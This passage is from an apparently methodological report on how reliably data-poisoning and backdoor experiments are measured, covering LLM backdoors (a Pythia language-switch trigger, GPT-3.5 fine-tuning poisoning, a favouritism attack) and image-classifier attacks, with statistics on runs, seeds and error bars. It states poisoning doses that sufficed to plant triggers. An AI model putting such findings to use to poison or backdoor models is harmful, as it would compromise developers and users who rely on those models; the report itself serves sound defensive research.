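Souly and colleagues also trained saved checkpoints of Pythia, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, on poisoned text to create a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They took checkpoints from three stages of pretraining and trained each on ten batches of poisoned text, using three seeds. The learning rate sets how much each batch changes the weights. When all three checkpoints used the same low rate, the attack worked well after four batches in every case. With the original rates, it needed roughly the same number of batches, but the results were noisier at the earliest checkpoint, where the rate was higher. Agreement between three seeds in one setting is therefore a poor guide to how much they would vary in another.

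The experiments that fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's paid service used more runs for some amounts of poison than for others. With 1,000 training examples, most amounts had two runs, but those from 30 to 60 poisoned examples had three because the outcomes varied more there. With 100,000 training examples, 40, 50 and 60 poisoned examples had two runs each, and every other amount had one. Concentrating runs around the point where the attack starts to succeed is a sensible use of a small budget. The trigger rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes, although the evidence was weakest for the largest dataset.

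Changing the learning rate had a larger effect. The number of poisoned examples needed for a trigger rate above 80% rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. The 250-document result from the pretraining experiment may also depend on training settings that were the same in all 72 runs.

### Pooling single runs

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov et al., February 2026) tested many conditions with one run each. The attack was meant to make a language model favour a chosen subject, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. Four models, four subjects and two versions of the poisoned data made 32 attacked runs. A run's score is the share of 50 questions, such as which president the model likes best, that the model answers by naming the attacker's subject.

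The experiments cost several thousand dollars, and Draganov and colleagues call repeating every condition five times "prohibitive", so they pooled the runs instead. They had 32 attacked runs, 32 clean controls, and 96 runs covering six ways of treating the poisoned data before training. They report an average score of 0.51 for the attacked runs and 0.0025 for the controls. But the individual scores they publish for the attacked runs average 0.44. The reported 0.51 matches the average for the 16 runs that used one of the two versions of the data.

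Either average supports the claim that the attack works in general. In 30 of the 32 comparisons, the attacked model scored higher than its clean control, and in the other two both scored zero. If poisoning had no effect, 30 independent differences in the same direction would occur about once in 500 million experiments. A clean dataset has no subject, so the 32 clean results probably come from only eight trained models, each tested on all four subjects. This hardly weakens the conclusion, since no clean score was above 2%.

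The attack's success on a new subject is much less certain. The average score was 70% for Reagan, 52% for Catholicism, 41% for the United Kingdom and 13% for Stalin. Treating all 32 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of 32% to 55% for the overall average, but treating the four subjects as the sample widens it to 6% to 82%. A separate test on 30 public figures is better evidence about new subjects. The attack raised the score for many of them at each of three model sizes, but its strength varied unpredictably.

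### Why one run per cell hides the noise

To pool the 96 runs, arrange them in a table with 16 rows, one for each pair of victim and subject, and six columns, one for each treatment of the data. Each cell contains one run. Its score can be written as

$$
Y_{ij}=\mu+\alpha_i+\beta_j+\gamma_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}
$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of row $i$, and $\beta_j$ is the effect of treatment $j$. The interaction $\gamma_{ij}$ is any extra effect that treatment $j$ has on row $i$, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is run noise, which would change if the experimenter trained that cell again.

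With one run per cell, the data contain only the sum $\gamma_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$. Adding 10 points to the interaction in a cell and subtracting 10 from its noise gives exactly the same table. If a defense appears to fail on one victim, it may really be worse there, or the run may have been unlucky. With $r$ runs per cell, the number of independent comparisons available for estimating the noise is

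$$
16\times 6\times (r-1)
$$

which is zero when $r=1$. LibreTexts' *Two-factor ANOVA model with n = 1 (no replication)* describes the usual way out, which is to assume that the interaction is zero and treat everything left after fitting the rows and columns as noise. University of Texas at Austin's *Small Experiments* recommends this only when the experimenter knows in advance that the interaction is negligible.

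For the 96 published scores, the leftover variation has a standard deviation of 9.6 points (calculated for this report). But the interaction probably isn't zero. Tukey's test, which looks for one simple kind of interaction, gives a p-value of 0.003. The most effective treatment lowered high scores by more points than low ones, as expected when some scores are already near zero.

One of the six treatments only removed a random 10% of the data, which should barely affect the attack. Its 16 runs can therefore be paired with the 16 undefended runs on the same data and treated as near-repeats, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. The differences within pairs imply a standard deviation of about 10 points for a single run. For one victim, OLMo-2, the score for Stalin was 2% without the removal and 35% with it. Random deletion is unlikely to strengthen an attack that much, so neither score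 deserves much weight.

### Which defenses the pooled runs can rank

Each treatment's average covers 16 runs:

| Treatment of the poisoned data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 55.7% |
| Filter by a language model | 53.3% |
| Word-frequency filter with a clean copy for comparison | 52.8% |
| Word-frequency filter | 51.6% |
| Filter by a language model told about the attack | 47.7% |
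| Paraphrasing every answer | 35.9% |

Draganov and colleagues publish a variance for each average, between 0.03 and 0.07, but most of it comes from differences between victims and subjects. Those differences largely cancel when a reader compares two treatments row by row. By this report's calculation, the difference between two averages compared this way has a margin of error of about 7 points, or 10 if the reader compares all 15 pairs. Only paraphrasing clearly differs from every other treatment. The order of the top four could easily change if someone repeated the experiment.

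The informed language-model filter lowered the score by 8 points compared with random removal, with a 95% interval of 4 to 12, but by 3 points compared with the undefended runs, with an interval of about −3 to 9. Both baselines are reasonable, so the evidence that this filter helps is weak.

Single cells are even less reliable. GPT-4.1 mini named the United Kingdom on 52% of questions after paraphrasing, compared with 36% after random removal. This 16-point gap could be due to chance, since two single runs with this much noise can differ by up to about 27 points, so it does not establish that paraphrasing strengthens this attack.

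Repeating a few cells would have been enough to measure the noise without using five times the compute. Fine-tuning one of the open models took about an hour on one graphics processor, so a second run in 16 cells would have taken about 16 more hours. Those runs would have been enough to estimate the standard deviation with a margin of about −25% to +50%.

### Claims for one run, three runs and a pooled set

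One successful run can prove that an attack is possible if a comparable clean model doesn't show the same behaviour. Bordt and Pawelczyk had such a control for their poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model, because an existing model had been trained the same way except for their experiments. But one success only puts the success rate above 5%, and one failure rules out almost nothing. Comparing two single runs is informative only if the difference is much larger than the noise measured in similar runs.

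Three successes in three runs are evidence that an attack works fairly often, but not that it works reliably. When the result is an average trigger rate, the confidence interval from three seeds is usually too wide to show anything but a very large effect.

A pooled set of runs can precisely estimate the average over the conditions it contains, and can rank treatments that differ by more than the margin of error. Souly and colleagues' 24 runs with 250 documents are strong evidence that 250 documents usually work across the tested models. The claim that 250 documents reliably backdoor a 13-billion-parameter model depends on three runs and on the assumption that the smaller models are a good guide to the largest.

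## Judging a published success rate

A poisoning paper usually gives its main result as a percentage in a table, where a rate from ten training runs looks the same as one from a thousand. Readers often have to work out how many runs there were, and what differed between them, from the text, an appendix or the error bars.

### Old attacks under common conditions

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues re-tested four well-known attacks. Two of them, feature collision and Convex Polytope, target a single image. Feature collision makes the poisoned images resemble that image in the network's internal representation. The other two attacks, the clean-label backdoor and the hidden trigger backdoor, teach the network to react to a small patch.

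The original experiments, with 30 trials for feature collision and 50 for Convex Polytope, used the same pretrained models in every trial, so the results couldn't show how well the attacks would work on other networks. In the re-test, each of the 100 trials drew one of ten trained networks, a target, a class to poison and the images to alter. The published standard errors treat these trials as independent. For victims that start from a pretrained network, the standard errors are right for those ten networks but too small for networks in general, because about ten trials share each network.

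They first re-created each attack's original setup and then changed one condition at a time:

| Attack | Original setup | Common training practice | ResNet-18 victim | Smaller image changes | Pretraining on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% (same as original) | 80% | 100% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 10% | 2% |
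| Hidden trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 59% | 25% |

"Common training practice" here means training with stochastic gradient descent on normalized, randomly flipped and cropped images. In the last column, the victim starts from a network pretrained on a different dataset. Three of the original setups pretrained and fine-tuned the victim on overlapping data, while the clean-label backdoor setup trained it from scratch.

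Most of these changes are far too large to be chance. Feature collision's fall from 92% to 51% has a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 51 percentage points, by Newcombe's method. The hidden trigger backdoor's fall from 69% to 59% could be chance, since two sets of 100 trials can easily differ by that much. Ten trials per condition, the number in the original hidden trigger experiments, would have been too few to reliably detect much larger falls. A fall from seven successes in ten to two in ten, close to the drop from 69% to 18%, has a p-value of 0.07 (these figures were calculated for this report).

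The choice of classes had less effect than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest in their main text, where they describe a dramatic change. In their appendix, the success rate rose from 80% on the original pair to 92% on random pairs for feature collision, and from 83% to 88% for Convex Polytope. Only the first difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02).

The size of the dataset mattered more. With 1% of the data poisoned, Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% with 500 training images to 26% with 50,000, while the clean-label backdoor's rose from 6% to 92%. A reader comparing two papers that both poisoned 1% of the data therefore needs to check the size of each dataset too.

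### What an error bar of 7.07 means

Schwarzschild and colleagues normally calculate their error bars with the standard-error formula, $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$ for $N$ trials. If a result has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, they replace $\hat p$ with ½, which gives $1/(2\sqrt N)$, the largest standard error possible with $N$ trials. This avoids a misleading "±0" when every trial succeeds, but it produces entries such as "100.00 ± 7.07", whose upper end is above 100%. Solving $1/(2\sqrt N)=0.0707$ gives $N=50$, so the attack succeeded in all 50 trials.

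An exact limit is easier to interpret. When all trials have the same outcome, the measured success rate is 0% or 100%. The table, calculated for this report, compares the printed error with the distance from that rate to the two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson limit.

| Trials | Printed error | Distance to the exact 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 points | 13.7 points |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 7.1 points |
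| 100 | 5.0 points | 3.6 points |

When no trial succeeds, the reported error matches the 95% interval at 50 trials by coincidence. At 25 trials, someone who reads "0.0 ± 10.0" as a 95% interval will overestimate the evidence against the attack. The rule also makes the error drop abruptly, from ±5.0 points for four successes in 100 trials to ±2.2 for five.

Readers can also use error bars to estimate how many trials an experiment had. In the experiment on dataset size, feature collision's first entry is 46.30 ± 6.79%, which fits 25 successes in 54 trials. The other entries for three of the four attacks fit between 49 and 53 trials, although the main text gives 100 trials for the results in that part of the paper.

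A percentage alone can sometimes show that a rate wasn't measured over 100 trials. The benchmark's main text puts Convex Polytope's success under common training practice at 19.09%, but 100 trials can only give a whole percentage, and 19.09% requires at least 110. The appendix puts the same rate at 12.00%. The discrepancy hardly matters here, because both figures are far below 88%. The main table and the appendix also disagree on feature collision in one transfer test (22% and 16%), so a reader who wants to cite such a number should check both.

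Twenty-five trials per attack are too few to rank the two best attacks for training from scratch on TinyImageNet. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 trials (44%) and gradient matching in 8 (32%), and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.56 for the difference. The table still shows the 44% in bold as the best result.

### How often papers repeat their runs

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Overall, 58% of defenses were tested against an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%).

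The review also lists what its public data file records about each paper, including datasets, models, attacks, poisoning rates and metrics, but not repeated runs or error bars. The review therefore doesn't show what share of papers repeated their trainings, and no other count for the field seems to exist.

Abad and colleagues' experiments show why repetition is rare in large comparisons. They tested 15 defenses against five attacks on three datasets, with four kinds of network and four poisoning rates, or about 3,600 combinations in all. The 2,798 experiments that finished were enough for roughly one run per combination, and they took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. Running each of these ten times would have taken more than four and a half years of computing.

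Abad and colleagues did repeat one setup ten times, with BadNets poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the trigger rate fluctuated strongly for more than half. The test covers one attack at a low dose, so we can't tell from it how much the other results would vary. But the fluctuation is a good reason to trust the review's averages over many combinations more than any single result. The researchers recommend repeating runs and reporting the spread in future evaluations.

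### What authors say about cost

Authors who submit to the AI conference NeurIPS state in a checklist whether their paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. According to the guidelines, they should answer yes only if the paper reports this at least for the experiments that support its main claims. They should also state what varied between runs and whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error.

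Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study hidden marks that let the owner of a deliberately poisoned dataset tell authorized users about the poison. They report no error bars because they had a single graphics processor and thought repeating all the attacks would take too much computation. They argue that their results still follow the trends their theory predicts. That is a reasonable argument for the trends, because a steady change over several settings is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but it doesn't show how uncertain any one success rate is.

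Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, planted backdoors in models that generate both images and text. They also answered no, citing the cost, and argued that counting successes over 1,000 outputs already gives "a stable empirical signal". A thousand outputs determine a rate near 55% to within about three points, but only for the trained model that produced them. They also point to consistent results across models and scenarios, which is better evidence because it comes from separate training runs.

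Cost also led Draganov and colleagues to pool single runs of language models. As a compromise, other authors repeat a representative part of their experiments and give error bars only for that part. These examples show that authors name cost as an obstacle, but not how common the problem is. Authors who repeated their runs have nothing to explain, so a search for such explanations mostly finds papers that didn't.

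Some papers repeat every experiment. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) used five seeds for each one. Its results tables contain 160 combinations of task, attack, attacker's goal and model, which is 800 training runs by this report's count. Three of its four tasks use small greyscale images, so each run takes relatively little computation.

### An order for reading a result

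The questions below are in the order a reader needs the answers. For example, the number of trials is hard to interpret until the reader knows what counts as a trial.

1. What counts as a trial? It may be a training run, a target or a single triggered input. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, they used each poisoned dataset on two different victims. Their error bar for Bullseye Polytope, 8.5 ± 1.97%, fits 200 independent trials, although there were only 100 sets of poison. If both victims always had the same outcome, the standard error would be 2.8 points.
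2. What did the seed change? A new seed may give the victim new starting weights, or it may also select new images to poison. If every trial uses the same pretrained network, the result applies to that network.
3. How many targets were there, and how many runs on each? Eighty runs on ten targets can be worth far fewer than 80 independent ones, as the gradient-matching results showed. It also matters how the authors chose the targets, because Xu and colleagues found large differences in difficulty.
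4. What is the error bar? If the paper doesn't define it, a reader can calculate $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$ for a yes-or-no result and see whether it matches. The same check exposed the ten trials behind the comparison of Convex Polytope with and without adversarial training.
5. Did the authors choose the attack or the defense on the same seeds that they report? If so, the published rate includes some of the luck that decided the choice.
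6. What does a zero rule out? With $n$ independent runs and no success, the upper bound is $1-0.05^{1/n}$. The bound says something about a defense only if the same attack works without it.

### The order applied to one table

Corallo and colleagues compared two kinds of model on a multiplication task. The model sees a handwritten digit, receives a second digit as a number, and has to give the product. An ordinary neural network learns to produce the answer directly. The other model, built with a system called DeepProbLog, uses a neural network only to read the handwritten digit and leaves the multiplication to a fixed logic program. The attacker poisons 10% of the training data, adding a trigger to the images and changing the product to a chosen answer. For BadNets, which uses a small patch as its trigger, the results were:

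| Attacker's answer | Ordinary network | Network with logic program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 ± 0.1% | 99.9 ± 0.0% |
| 1 | 80.1 ± 39.5% | 8.2 ± 3.5% |
| 13 | 59.9 ± 48.9% | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| 24 | 80.7 ± 38.3% | 10.0 ± 0.1% |
| 81 | 80.1 ± 39.5% | 7.3 ± 3.1% |

Each percentage is the trigger rate averaged over five trained models. Corallo and colleagues count only images that the model classified correctly before they added the trigger and whose correct label wasn't already the attacker's target. Thousands of test images contribute to each rate, but the sample size for a claim about the attack is five models.

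The description of the protocol gives the number of seeds but doesn't state whether a new seed also selects new images to poison. Five runs for each of the attacker's five answers make 25 runs per kind of model. If the same five seeds were used for every answer, one unlucky seed could have caused several of the failures, so the 25 runs may not be independent.

The number after "±" is a standard deviation over seeds. If a trigger rate averages 59.9%, its standard deviation can't exceed √(0.599 × 0.401), or 49.0 points, when the calculation divides by the number of runs. The published value is 48.9, so every run must have ended close to 0% or 100%. Three successful runs and two failures fit both numbers. The results for 1, 24 and 81 each fit four successes and one failure.

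For the answer 1, the published average and standard deviation imply four BadNets runs at about 99.8% and one at about 1.1%. FTrojan, another attack in the same table, never planted a backdoor in this task, and its rate for the answer 1 was also 1.1%. For the answer 24, the rates are about 4.1% for failed BadNets runs and 3.8% for FTrojan. The networks in the failed BadNets runs therefore seem to have learned nothing about the trigger.

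The backdoor behind the 59.9% figure was probably either complete or absent in each run, as in *SilentCall*, rather than working on about 60% of inputs. The useful figure is then the share of runs in which it took hold. For three runs out of five, the Wilson interval extends from 23% to 88%, and for four out of five, from 38% to 96%. The table is therefore no evidence that 13 is a harder answer to plant than 1. The accompanying text gives the ordinary network's trigger rate for 13 as 84% or more for all the attacks it discusses, which matches the paper's results for addition but not the 59.9% for multiplication.

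A dagger in the published table appears to mark the better model in each pair, however small the difference. For the answer 0 and the image-warping attack WaNet, the two averages are 95.0% and 96.3%, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.5 points. With five seeds, that difference is too small to establish which model is better.

Corallo and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training images for choosing models and testing attack settings, and kept the test images for the final results, so their choices weren't fitted to the test images. Those choices could still have favored lucky seeds, and that luck would carry over unless the final runs used new seeds, which the protocol doesn't specify. They used the same attack settings for both kinds of model, so any such luck is more likely to affect the size of the success rates than the comparison between the models.

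The success rate for 13 is zero for every seed, because no two digits multiply to 13 and the logic program can't produce that answer however the network classifies the image. Unlike with the zeros earlier in the report, more runs couldn't make this conclusion more certain. Five runs without a success would normally leave an upper bound of 45% on the success rate, and comparing them with three successes in five gives a p-value of 0.17, which is weak evidence of a difference.

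A similar argument covers most of the other answers. Suppose the trigger makes the network read every image as a 4. The program then answers 24 only when the second digit is 6, which happens about one time in ten. Corallo and colleagues call this limit the target's reachability. It is about 10% for 1, 24 and 81, close to the measured rates, but 100% for 0, because the answer is always 0 when the trigger makes the network read a zero. The limit assumes that the trigger causes the same misreading every time, which experiments can check.

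FTrojan also scored 0.0% for the answer 13, against both kinds of model. The logic program can't explain the zero for the ordinary network, which doesn't have one. Corallo and colleagues found that the same attack worked on plain digit recognition, and they left its arithmetic results out of their main discussion. Because the attack also failed against the ordinary network, its failure isn't evidence that the logic program protects a model.
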